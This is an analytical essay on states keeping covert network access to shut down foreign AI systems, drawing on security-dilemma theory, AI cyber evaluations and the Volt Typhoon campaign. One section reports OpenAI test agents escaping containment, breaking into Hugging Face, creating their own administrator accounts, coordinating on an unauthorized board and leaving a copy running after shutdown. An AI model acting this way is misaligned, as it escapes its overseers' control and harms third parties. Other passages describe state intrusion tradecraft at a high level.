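# Emergency access for shutting down a foreign AI system, and why it resembles preparation for attack

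## Why an emergency shutdown might need access in advance, and why that access looks hostile

A foothold is unauthorized access to a computer network that an intruder keeps for later use. States use footholds to spy on one another. Some also establish them before a conflict so that they can disrupt systems when it begins, which is called prepositioning. A state worried about dangerous AI could also keep a foothold in a foreign network only to disable an AI system there in an emergency. We call this shutdown access.

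Suppose engineers at an AI data center find an administrator account that none of them created, and their country's security service traces it to a foreign government. Nobody has used the account to copy or damage anything. The host state (the state on whose territory the network lies) must then decide what the account is for. The access holder (the state that put it there) might truthfully say it would use the account only to stop an AI system that had escaped its owner's control. A government that planned to steal the model, or to wreck the data center on the first day of a war, would say the same.

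The host state can't determine what a foothold is for just by studying it, because the payload is separate from the access. The payload is the code or command that produces an effect, such as copying files, halting a computing job or cutting the power. Whoever holds the access can send the payload months after getting in, or minutes before they want the effect. The foothold does give some hints, since access to the cooling controls is of little use for stealing documents. But an administrator account on the machines that run a model would be about equally useful for theft, sabotage or an emergency shutdown.

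No state has publicly acknowledged keeping access for this purpose, so all the evidence is by analogy. It comes from cases such as the Chinese intrusions that American agencies attribute to a group called Volt Typhoon, and from proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project they found intolerable.

### The argument from time

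The case for shutdown access is mostly a case about timing, and it runs like this:

1. An AI emergency may leave only hours in which to act.
2. Entering a defended network has usually taken weeks or months.
3. So a state that wants to be able to disable a foreign AI system must have its access in place before the emergency starts.

The case for advance access also depends on an unstated premise, that the host state will be unwilling or unable to switch the system off itself. If it would do so when asked, nobody would need access in advance.

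The claim about hours is largely conjecture, since nobody has yet lived through the kind of emergency the argument imagines. The claim about weeks or months is better supported. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan pointed out that armies build conventional weapons at home and carry them abroad when they need them, whereas an attacker who wants to do significant, targeted damage through a network usually has to enter that network first. The attacker studies the target from inside, writes code to fit it, and sometimes rehearses on a replica. The resulting code rarely works against anything else. Buchanan added that all this holds even when the state only wants an option for deterrence or for a contingency. Shutdown access would be such an option. His standard example, given in the Defense One interview *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, is Stuxnet, the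 sabotage of Iranian nuclear facilities that press reports attribute to the United States and Israel. It followed months if not years of reconnaissance inside Iranian networks.

An AI data center would require the same kind of preparation. The access holder would need to know which machines run the system, whether its jobs restart automatically after a failure, and whether there is a second copy in another building.

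The argument leaves out how hard it is to maintain access. Rebecca Slayton, who reviewed Buchanan's book for *Roundtable 10-6* by Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), gave three reasons. Intruders have trouble staying inside systems that have no connection to the internet. The longer they wait, the more likely they are to be found. And the target may change its computers at any time and close the opening, deliberately or by accident. Dependable shutdown access to a data center would therefore be much more intrusive than "a foothold, just in case" suggests. A state would have to break in, check that it was still in, and break in again after each rebuild, for years, with some chance of discovery every time.

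### What AI does to the time an intrusion takes

The premise that an intrusion takes weeks or months is based on human intruders, and test results in 2026 cast doubt on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first to finish all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model.

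AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower centers on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and cooling systems. Someone trying to stop a data center might turn off such equipment. On shorter tasks, AISI measures how long a job, in expert working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of 8 months the previous November. The two newest models came out well above either trend.

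These results weaken the timing argument less than they appear to, because in both simulations the attacker starts with access to the network. Nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said that it could not be sure Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. The case for advance access depends on how quickly an intruder can first get into a network, and the tests provide almost no evidence about this because they measure how quickly it gets from initial access to full control.

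If an AI model can explore the target's network and tailor the tools in an afternoon, an access holder has less reason to keep network maps and ready-made tools inside the target. One inconspicuous account might be enough. This would make the foothold harder to find. It would also make its purpose harder to determine if it were found, because most of the evidence would appear only when the foothold was used.

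AI may also shorten the time needed to break in to hours, even against good defenses. The timing argument would then fail, because a state could wait for the emergency before breaking in, and keeping a foothold in advance would be provocative with little benefit. The tests don't establish that entry has become this fast. A state also couldn't be sure that a given data center can be entered in an afternoon without trying it, which would itself be an intrusion.

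### Confined systems and scattered ones

Shutdown access also depends on the AI system staying where it is. A large model needs many specialized chips. If it runs in one known data center, whoever controls the machines there can stop it by halting its jobs, revoking its credentials or cutting its power, so a foothold in that data center might be enough to shut it down.

If a system has copied itself onto rented or stolen machines in several countries, the foothold would let the access holder shut down only one copy. Shutting down the others would require access to networks that nobody could have listed in advance, belonging to companies with no connection to AI, in states that may have no quarrel with anyone. Covering those networks would mean planting footholds almost everywhere, which would alarm many more governments and still not guarantee a shutdown. Shutdown access is therefore useful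 only in the short period after a system has become dangerous and before it has spread.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest real event happened in July 2026, and no foreign government helped end it. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. On July 8 the models, running as agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps by themselves), got past the controls and reached the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to their test.

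METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 traded messages and files on an unauthorized board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The models also broke into four accounts on four publicly available services, according to an OpenAI update reported by Fortune (2026).

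OpenAI reported that the agents went from running code in a single part of Hugging Face's system to administrative control across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. This is the most useful figure for the timing argument, and it is stronger evidence than a simulation because Hugging Face is a working company with real defenders. It supports the claim that an AI emergency could unfold in hours. The agents also broke in within about three days of reaching the internet, which weakens the claim that intrusions take weeks. Entry may not be as quick at other targets, however. The agents got in through a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's business is to accept datasets from the public, while the operator of a closely guarded AI data center has no reason to allow that kind of access.

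Two companies stopped the agents, each on its own machines and with its own administrators' access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, describes how its staff closed the route the intruder had used to enter, removed the foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI's staff acted later, after an alert on July 19 led them to the agents' activity. On July 20 they connected it to the break-in. They stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created for themselves, and cut off the message board. By July 23 OpenAI had reported that every workload of that model family was shut down, but it then found another copy running and shut it down on July 29.

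OpenAI had full and lawful control of the machines throughout, but it was slow to act because it did not know that anything needed stopping. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to halt it. On July 5, after an outage, the company took the compromised service offline, and two days later it let the tests resume. The agents returned to the internet on July 8, and OpenAI did not understand what they had done until twelve days later.

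On July 16, even the victim, Hugging Face, did not know which model was behind the attack. A foreign state that already had access to OpenAI's data center and wanted to help would therefore not have known whose machines to disable. To find out, it would have had to monitor OpenAI's systems continuously from the inside, which is espionage. Shutdown access would probably have to include such surveillance to work in time, so a host state that discovered the access would be right to suspect spying.

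The incident is weaker evidence about cases where the owner refuses to act. OpenAI wanted the agents stopped once it understood the situation, and because the models ran on its own infrastructure, it could stop them by switching them off there, even though their activity had reached several outside services. AI also speeds up defense. Hugging Face used it to detect the intrusion and analyze more than 17,000 logged events, and estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Defenders who work at that pace will find old footholds sooner, regardless of who planted them or why.

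The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company's model had carried out the same break-in, and wrote that it would be an international crisis. The agents would have acted the same way in his version, and only the assumptions officials used to interpret the evidence would have changed.

### The security dilemma

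International relations scholars call this kind of problem a security dilemma. Steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe and provoke a response, even though neither wants a fight. The idea goes back to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. The dilemma arises because no authority above states can guarantee their promises. A government can rarely be certain of a neighbor's intentions, and if it waits to find out it may wait too long, so it judges the neighbor largely by its capabilities. Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of Buchanan's book, added that capabilities are also hard to judge in cyberspace, because a hacking capability works only while it stays secret, whereas states used to have reasonable information about each other's weapons.

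In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether an observer can tell preparations to attack from preparations to defend.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive preparations look alike** | The most dangerous case. Any arming looks like a threat, and striking first pays. | The dilemma persists but is milder. States can often make themselves safe without endangering others much. |
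| **An observer can tell them apart** | No real dilemma, though aggression is tempting. An aggressor's preparations give warning. | The safest case. Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, and attacks seldom pay. |

Buchanan writes in Defense One that walls and towers worry neighbors less than bombers and tanks do, because walls can't move. A foothold doesn't show whether it is meant for attack or defense, so it belongs in the upper row of the table, even when its purpose is shutdown. Which column it belongs in is disputed.

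### Buchanan's argument and its critics

Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma applies this theory to network intrusions. One of the three claims it rests on is that a state must enter a network well ahead of time if it wants the option of doing serious damage through it.

He also argues that intrusion is a good way for a government to protect itself, because seeing into an adversary's computers lets it learn which tools the adversary is preparing and whom it means to target. The US National Security Agency, for example, broke into the computers of Chinese hackers for this purpose. If the Chinese side had found the intruders, it could not have confirmed that they had come only to defend.

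Buchanan argues that every intrusion into an important network threatens its owner, whatever the reason for it, because the intruder's intentions can change while the access remains. He points to the attacks that erased data at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company. Each required no more access than a purely defensive intrusion would, and some may have required less. An intrusion can also do damage by accident. In Defense One, he recounts Edward Snowden's claim that a botched espionage operation took down the whole Syrian internet in 2012, though he says it is hard to know whether the details are true.

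Buchanan thinks a government's reaction to finding an intruder depends on how much it trusts the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how threatening it considers intrusions in general. A data center that runs a country's most advanced AI would be highly critical, and rival states would have little trust in each other, so a hostile reaction would be more likely.

Shutdown access fits the theory, with one difference. When a state breaks into a system only to observe and the victim fears an attack, the victim is mistaken, and better information might correct the mistake. But a host state that discovers shutdown access and concludes that a foreign government has prepared the means to disable its data center is right, because the access exists for that purpose. The two governments would disagree only about when the holder would use it, which depends entirely on the holder's intentions.

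Buchanan's critics accept most of his account of how intrusions work but doubt what he infers from it. Slayton objected to the idea that offense has the advantage in cyberspace. She argued that getting into an ordinary office network is far easier than getting into an isolated one in a hostile country, so the balance has to be judged for particular pairs of adversaries. She added that officials who proclaim the attacker's advantage are often asking for a bigger budget, and that security companies profit from alarm. Buchanan replied that he agreed the balance depends on the pair and had never claimed a general advantage, though Kello had also read him as accepting one. He said that policymakers' beliefs produce a security dilemma, and he cited officials up to President Obama who believed that offense was ahead. This reply seems sound as far as it goes, but it implies that if governments came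 to think of well-run data centers as hard to enter, some of the danger would ease even if nobody's intentions changed.

Slayton also found Buchanan's definition too narrow because it limits the motive for intrusion to a state's own cybersecurity, when states intrude for their security in general. Her example was Stuxnet, which was meant to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. With this correction, the theory better fits emergency shutdown access, because a state seeking that access would fear an AI system abroad, and the safety of its own networks would be at most part of its concern.

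Nina Kollars thought that a theory about states leaves out much of what happens, since skilled individuals move in and out of government service and a victim may be unable to tell which it is facing. Kello made a similar complaint, citing a 1998 break-in to American military systems that officials at first blamed on Iraq but that three teenagers and a twenty-year-old had carried out. Buchanan answered that states can do things no individual can, and he welcomed further work on the question. The objection also applies to the Hugging Face incident, a kind of case that none of them discussed in 2017 or 2018. The intruder was neither a state nor a person, and no human had intended the attack. A host state that finds a foothold will have to consider whether a government planted it or whether somebody's software did so while working on something else.

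The most important objection, made by Jon Lindsay, is that the escalation Buchanan fears has not occurred. States that discovered intrusions had done nothing, imposed sanctions, or responded covertly and with restraint. Lindsay cited wargames studied by Jacquelyn Schneider in which American players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. He argued that intruders mostly prefer to keep collecting intelligence, because a failed disruptive attack would reveal their method and end their ability to spy by the same route. He also suggested that steady competition between spies may help rivals avoid worse conflicts.

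Buchanan called the evidence mixed. He conceded that, as of 2018, no state had answered a cyberattack with a military strike, but officials had repeatedly mistaken spying for something more serious. In the late 1990s, Russian intruders went through unclassified American networks in a case known as Moonlight Maze. The intrusions were only espionage, but the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. Buchanan worried that officials would make this kind of mistake during an existing crisis, when leaders are less patient.

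The record up to that point supports Lindsay's side of the exchange, and anyone who predicts that the discovery of a foothold will lead to war should explain why so many discoveries have not. But his reasoning applies less well to shutdown access, for two reasons. The holder keeps this access in order to disrupt, so the host state can take less reassurance from the holder's wish to keep listening than it could with an ordinary spy. The holder would also use it in an AI emergency, when both governments would be frightened and short of time. Buchanan had that situation in mind, and Lindsay's record of restraint includes few examples of it.

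## Volt Typhoon: what was found and how investigators inferred its purpose

A host state that finds a quiet foothold in its systems has to work out its purpose. Since 2023, American investigators have reported many such footholds in power companies, waterworks and telephone networks, and attributed them to the Chinese group Volt Typhoon. Nobody has publicly reported that the group used any of them to break anything. The investigators still concluded that the group was prepositioning for a conflict, and they published enough evidence for outsiders to check their reasoning.

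### From Guam to Silent Train

Microsoft publicly described the group on May 24, 2023, and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning about it the same day. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), the group first broke into systems in mid-2021, on the American mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with important US military bases. The victims came from nine sectors, including communications, utilities, shipping, construction, education and government. Microsoft concluded with moderate confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Moderate confidence seems about right, because an ordinary spy would also want access to a government office or a university.

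By February 2024 the American agencies were more confident about the group's purpose. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI assessed with high confidence that the group was in office networks so that it could cross into operational technology and disrupt it. The agencies drew on what their staff had seen while helping victims. They had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. In some networks they saw signs that the group had kept access for at least five years, which would put the earliest entry more than two years before mid-2021.

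One of the victims was the municipal electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts. *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure*, by the security vendor CybelAngel, says the FBI telephoned the utility's assistant general manager in November 2023 and investigators then found traces of the intruders going back to February. SecurityWeek reported that the intruders were inside for about 300 days. They took data about the utility's operations. The Record, which also covered the break-in, noted that the total number of victims is unknown and that American officials had called any figure "likely an underestimate."

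Dragos, a company that specializes in protecting industrial equipment from hackers, reported in early 2026 that the activity had continued through 2025. It uses the name Voltzite for a group it links to Volt Typhoon. Briefly's *China-linked crew embedded in US energy networks*, a short digest of the press coverage, says that Voltzite had got into American electric, oil and gas companies and reached their control loops, the systems that keep an industrial process at its intended setting. The group prioritized making later disruption possible over stealing intellectual property.

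The fullest account of how the group reaches its victims is Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026), published on October 28. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecommunications company Lumen, had followed the group's traffic for three years. Silent Train is the researchers' name for a chain of hijacked devices, such as home routers and office firewalls, that the hackers put together for one operation and then took apart. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) quotes the lead researcher, Michael Horka, as saying that the group could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions averaged about four hours. The last device in the chain was in the United States, so the traffic looked domestic when it arrived. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* reports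 that each session targeted one to five victims, and often only one.

Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of victims, including telecommunications companies, government bodies, defense contractors, satellite operators, universities, and providers of water, energy and transport. The group struck most often in Hawaii, California and Texas. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the operation also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

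Horka warned Kapko against treating these observations as "a complete census" of the group's activity. Chains that exist for a few hours are easy to miss. The group also did reconnaissance by other routes, so the Silent Train traffic is a sample from one part of its work. A count of notified victims is therefore a minimum, and their mix of sectors may differ from that of all victims.

### Ordinary tools and long silences

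The group's methods leave investigators little evidence of its intent. It usually entered networks through a flaw in a router, firewall or remote-access device. CISA found that it rarely used malware after that. Its operators typed commands by hand, used Windows' built-in administrative tools, and signed in with real employees' accounts. In some cases, they may have avoided using those accounts outside office hours to avoid setting off an alarm.

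An analyst can often learn what malware was meant to do by taking it apart, but a login with a valid password leaves nothing comparable to examine. Briefly's digest mentions malware that Voltzite placed inside utilities, but describes it as a way to stay there, so the malware would not settle what the intruders intended either.

Once the operators had working passwords, they were mostly inactive. They returned occasionally to steal the passwords again, presumably because old ones stop working. At one victim, they probably copied the master database of user accounts from three central servers over four years, and at another they copied it twice in nine months. At a third, they took a network administrator's browsing history and returned about four months later for the passwords saved in the same browser. CISA inferred that the group wanted to keep its access rather than exploit it immediately.

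That inference is sound, but it doesn't show why the group was keeping the access. A military unit waiting for a war would behave this way. So would an intelligence service that had broken into more networks than its staff could monitor, or one that wanted a backup in case it lost a better source. Some hacking teams may only gain access for other teams to use, and they too would become inactive once they had finished. Access for shutting down a foreign AI system would also go unused for years by design, because its holder would have no reason to touch anything before an emergency.

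Deleted logs may also explain some of the lack of evidence that files were copied. CISA found that the group selectively deleted logs, and investigators on several of the Silent Train cases found that someone had erased or altered records there too. If the logs are gone, an investigator who sees no sign of copying can't rule it out.

### From access to purpose

The agencies did not publish their argument as a list of premises, but it can be reconstructed from what they and the companies reported:

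1. The group spends years of effort on keeping its access, so it expects the access to be useful later.
2. Many of the networks contain little that a spy would want.
3. Inside them, the group heads for the controls of physical equipment, and much of what it copies would help someone operate or damage that equipment.
4. Many victims are in places where American forces would need power, water, transport and communications in a Pacific conflict.
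5. A plan to disrupt those services in a crisis would explain all of this, while espionage would explain only part of it.
6. So the group is probably prepositioning.

The agencies wrote that the group's conduct was "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage." This is an argument by elimination, so it can be no more reliable than the investigators' understanding of how spies behave. Some pieces of evidence support it more strongly than others.

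One clue to Volt Typhoon's purpose was its choice of targets. CISA noted that some victims were small organizations with weak security that provided critical services to larger organizations or important locations. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, said the group was going after the particular electric and satellite companies whose loss would disrupt large parts of the American power system, CyberScoop reported in 2024. Theft of state or commercial secrets is an unlikely motive for breaking into such sites. A town's water department, for example, has no weapons designs or diplomatic cables. But a small network can be a way into a larger one, because suppliers often have access to their customers' systems.

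The presence of a utility on a list of victims does not rule out spying either. American officials describe QTFY, a separate Chinese operation, as espionage. Its targets included utilities as well as federal agencies, banks and hospitals, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*.

Volt Typhoon's movement toward operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, is much better evidence of its purpose. CISA described a water utility where, over nine months, the group moved from a file server to the server that manages user accounts and then to a machine next to the control systems. There it looked through saved connections that may have given it a way into water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. At another site it reached one control system and could have reached a second. It also tried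 manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment. In one case it copied diagrams of relays and switchgear, the devices that route and cut electric current.

Someone looking for documents has little reason to do any of this. Neither does someone using the utilities only to reach other networks, because pumps and breakers don't lead to them. The movement doesn't show whether the group could have caused damage. At about the time of the advisory, Dragos reported that it had not yet seen Voltzite show actions or capabilities that could disrupt industrial systems, according to Dark Reading's *Volt Typhoon Hits Multiple Electric Utilities, Expands Cyber Activity*. The group could still have had a payload ready in Beijing. The later finding about control loops suggests that by 2025 the group had come closer to being able to cause damage.

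The diagrams are also a little ambiguous. An intelligence service might want to know how a rival's grid works without having decided to attack it, as armies map foreign bridges. Such information is both intelligence and preparation for an attack, and the difference depends on a decision that may not have been made yet.

The locations of the footholds link them to a particular war. The Record reported that the group chose targets on Guam and near other American bases to slow any mobilization of forces. If that is right, the group was selecting its targets rather than collecting whatever networks it could open, and it was not a criminal gang, which would have no interest in the Pacific. But networks near a base are also useful for spying on it. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reported for NPR that officials see the same targets as excellent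 for gathering intelligence and as places where an adversary could cause physical damage.

Population may also explain why two of the three states appear in the Silent Train findings. California and Texas have the most people, so both would probably be near the top of almost any list of victims. Hawaii has a small population, so its presence at the top is more informative. But Hawaii also has many military headquarters and contractors with secrets to steal, so its presence is clearer evidence of an interest in American forces in the Pacific than of sabotage.

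The absence of any disruption so far is the least informative evidence of Volt Typhoon's purpose. It counts against criminals, who would have tried to make money from their access within five years, and against a government that wanted to cause damage in peacetime, which would have had plenty of chances. But it doesn't help an observer in peacetime distinguish prepositioning from espionage, because neither would cause disruption before a crisis.

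For the utilities, the official conclusion looks well supported, mainly by the group's movement toward equipment controls. The agencies may also have had secret intelligence about the group's orders, which they would not have published in an advisory. Even so, the argument supports only the conclusion that the group wanted the option to disrupt. Investigators cannot tell from a water utility's logs whether Chinese leaders would use that option, or over what.

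### Signs that the group also spies

Some of the best evidence for espionage comes from organizations that also warn of disruption. Lumen (2023) described the network of hijacked routers that the group used before Silent Train as essential for "strategic intelligence collection operations." In April 2026, CISA and agencies in several other countries warned that groups such as Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon, another Chinese group, use hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). That warning covered several groups, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

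The Silent Train findings are harder to set aside, because the researchers listed data theft among the uses for which the group reserved the network, Help Net Security reported. The data could be passwords and equipment diagrams, which would fit prepositioning, or a defense contractor's files. A related finding fits spying better. Cisco researchers found malware on devices that manage company networks, where it copied records of control sessions and the keys that protect the traffic, which would help someone read that traffic. But Cisco tracks these hackers under a separate name and says only that their infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train.

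The mix of victims also points to espionage, because most were organizations likely to hold secrets a spy would want. They were government entities, defense contractors and universities with defense ties, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which was relaying DiMolfetta's report. The argument about a small waterworks rests partly on the premise that the target has little intelligence value, and that premise is false for these organizations.

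Black Lotus Labs nevertheless interpreted the pattern as an effort to keep access to systems that support American military and civilian operations, especially in an Indo-Pacific crisis. It also noted that the group repeatedly targeted management platforms, the software administrators use to monitor and control all of an organization's machines. An intruder who controls such a platform can shut down many machines at once, but can also read data from many machines, with less need to move between them and risk being noticed. Any competent intruder would therefore be expected to prefer these platforms, whatever the purpose.

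The most likely explanation for all this evidence is that one organization both prepares attacks and steals documents. Bamber and Shelley treat it this way, calling the campaign espionage and also recording the assessment that it was prepositioning for a conflict over Taiwan. Alternatively, several Chinese teams might share the same hijacked routers, in which case outsiders may be using one name for two units, one that prepares attacks and one that steals documents. The agencies could also have been wrong about the utilities, but that would not explain the interest in pumps and switchgear.

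If Volt Typhoon both spies and prepares attacks, then knowing that a foothold belongs to the group isn't enough to tell what the foothold is for. The evidence from the waterworks doesn't show why the group is in a contractor's email system, though investigators may assume from its reputation that it is preparing an attack there. A state that kept access to a foreign AI system in order to shut it down in an emergency would face the same difficulty, because investigators would judge that access by what the state's hackers had done elsewhere.

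### The same tests at an AI data center

The host state's investigators might reason about the unexplained administrator account in their AI data center the way the American agencies reasoned about the intrusions into the utilities.

| Evidence | At a small utility | At an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| **What a spy could steal** | Very little, so theft is an unlikely motive. | Some of the most valuable files in the country, so theft is the first suspicion. |
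| **Movement toward power and cooling controls** | Suggests preparation for disruption. | Suggests preparation for disruption, either as sabotage or as an emergency shutdown. |
| **Location** | Nearness to a base suggests a link to a war. | Suggests little, because operators need land, electricity and fast network connections. |
| **Years without damage** | Fits both espionage and prepositioning. | Fits espionage, prepositioning and shutdown access. |
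| **Other victims** | Hundreds, enough to show a pattern. | Perhaps none, or a handful. |

The first row is the most damaging. An AI data center may hold a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to develop it. Investigators would therefore have good reason to suspect theft. Chinese state hackers have reportedly targeted AI companies, and in July 2026 one group sent AI experts false invitations to a policy committee to steal their passwords (Greig, 2026, *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*).

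A break-in at a data center company has a rough precedent. Route Fifty's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center* (2025) reports that American agencies assessed that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that mostly enters telecommunications networks, had probably got into Digital Realty. DomainTools' *Salt Typhoon* (2024) judged that this group was collecting intelligence, unlike other "Typhoon" groups. The comparison is loose because Digital Realty houses equipment for telephone companies, cloud providers and governments, and a spy would probably want their traffic. Still, an investigator who went by precedent would suspect espionage first.

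A long silence from an intruder does not rule out theft. Model weights are valuable now, so a thief has reason to take them at the first chance. But companies replace their best models every few months, and a patient thief could be waiting for the next one, or could have already taken the last one and deleted the logs.

An intruder's movement toward the building's equipment would be less helpful for inferring purpose here than it was at the waterworks. CISA gave interference with server-room cooling as an example of the damage intruders could do. Investigators who found an intruder at the cooling controls could mostly rule out theft, but they would still have to determine whether the purpose was sabotage or emergency shutdown.

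The access holder could try to look less threatening by staying away from power and cooling. It would then need to reach the software that assigns work to the machines, which is the data center's equivalent of the management platforms that Silent Train was built to reach. That software would probably also offer a route to the model's weights, so the access would look like preparation for theft. Access to the cooling would look like preparation for sabotage, and no other position in the data center would make the access look intended for an emergency shutdown.

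Investigators also had many victims to compare in the Volt Typhoon case. A break-in at a single waterworks could not have revealed the group's interest in the Pacific. A state that wanted only shutdown access would enter only the few sites that run the most advanced AI, and the host state might find just one of those intrusions. If it found them all, and found none in the power grid, the ports or the telephone system, that would count against preparation for a general war. But the pattern would be equally consistent with an emergency measure, a campaign to steal AI models, or a campaign to cripple a rival's AI program.

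The access holder might enter the electric utility that supplies the data center instead of the data center itself. This foothold would look just like Volt Typhoon's because the utility would have little worth stealing, the intruder would move toward the breaker controls, and years would pass without damage. Investigators who followed the American reasoning would correctly conclude that a foreign government had prepared to cut the power, but nothing in the utility's network would connect the plan to an AI emergency. If the utility also served a military base, they would have an obvious explanation that had nothing to do with AI.

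## Volt Typhoon: how Washington and Beijing responded

American officials have responded to the discovery of Volt Typhoon mostly by cleaning up compromised systems and issuing warnings at home. The Chinese government has denied that the group is Chinese and later made a very similar accusation against the United States.

### What the United States did

The United States and its allies publicly blamed China in May 2023. The first practical countermeasure, that December, targeted the KV Botnet, a collection of hijacked home and small-office routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide the origin of its traffic. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* announced the operation on January 31, 2024. A court had allowed the FBI to enter hundreds of infected routers in the United States, delete the malware, and block the routers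 from contacting the devices that controlled the botnet. Most of the botnet's routers were Cisco and NetGear models too old to receive security updates. The department said the operation had not interfered with the routers' normal functions or collected the contents of anyone's traffic.

The cleanup had limited effects. Restarting a router would undo the block, and the group could then infect it again. The operation also left the group's footholds inside utilities in place, because the routers were only the route to them. The Record's *US confirms takedown of China-run botnet targeting home and office routers* quotes the FBI director, Christopher Wray, telling Congress about an operation "to shut down Volt Typhoon and the access it enabled." His words described the aim better than the result, since the FBI itself had called the botnet only part of the group's operation, as *Chinese hackers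 are positioning to strike U.S. critical infrastructure* (Meyer, 2024) reports.

The cleanup didn't escalate the conflict, largely because the obsolete routers were all in the United States. The agents had an American court's permission and didn't have to enter any computer in China. A host state can often respond this way because the affected machines are in its own jurisdiction. Whoever held the access loses some of it but has no new intrusion to answer. Officials' language was more warlike than the operation, and Wray promised to "hit the PRC hard and early" when announcing it.

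In 2026, the agencies still treated the problem as ongoing. Their April advisory called networks of hijacked devices a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable way" to connect across the internet (quoted in Bloomberg Government). On May 5, CISA started the CI Fortify program (The Washington Times, 2026). The agency wants utilities to be able to cut themselves off from the internet, telephone networks and outside suppliers during a conflict, keep essential services running, and quickly repair any damage an intruder causes. These measures are purely defensive, and they also make the footholds less valuable to whoever holds them. The same preparation at an AI data center could defeat an emergency shutdown from abroad, even a well-justified one.

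In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* reported that top Trump administration officials had said the Pentagon would pursue more offensive cyber strikes against China. Such strikes would escalate the conflict because they would reach into Chinese networks. No strike in response to Volt Typhoon has become public, but governments seldom announce these operations, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none took place.

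American officials also use the word "offensive" loosely. A Justice Department official described the federal seizure of three internet domains from QTFY, the Chinese espionage operation, as "going on the offensive," according to CyberScoop. The seizure was much closer to the router cleanup than to a strike.

Bill Gertz, who wrote the Washington Times report, complained that Chinese attacks had continued with little or no response from Congress or several presidents. His complaint gives too little weight to the cleanup and the advisories, but he is right that the public record shows little that would have penalized Beijing for the campaign.

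### Beijing's denials

China's main public rebuttal came from the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), a state body, in three reports during 2024. *Volt Typhoon* (2024), published in April, claimed that the hackers had more in common with ransomware gangs, criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment. It alleged that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection to get bigger budgets, and that Microsoft and other companies wanted government contracts. In July, CVERC claimed that the accusation was also meant to protect Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants.

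CVERC based its ransomware claim on a thin technical link. It cited reports by two security companies, ThreatMon and Trellix, whose lists of technical traces included a sample from a gang called Dark Power, according to The Record. CVERC also treated a statement by the security company Mandiant as contradicting CISA's warning that Volt Typhoon exploited remote-access products, but Mandiant had written only that it had not directly seen the group break into one such product. Analysts at the security companies SentinelOne and Recorded Future found the criminal explanation "unpersuasive and at odds with available evidence," The Washington Times (2024) reported. The group also went years without demanding a ransom, which is further evidence against that explanation.

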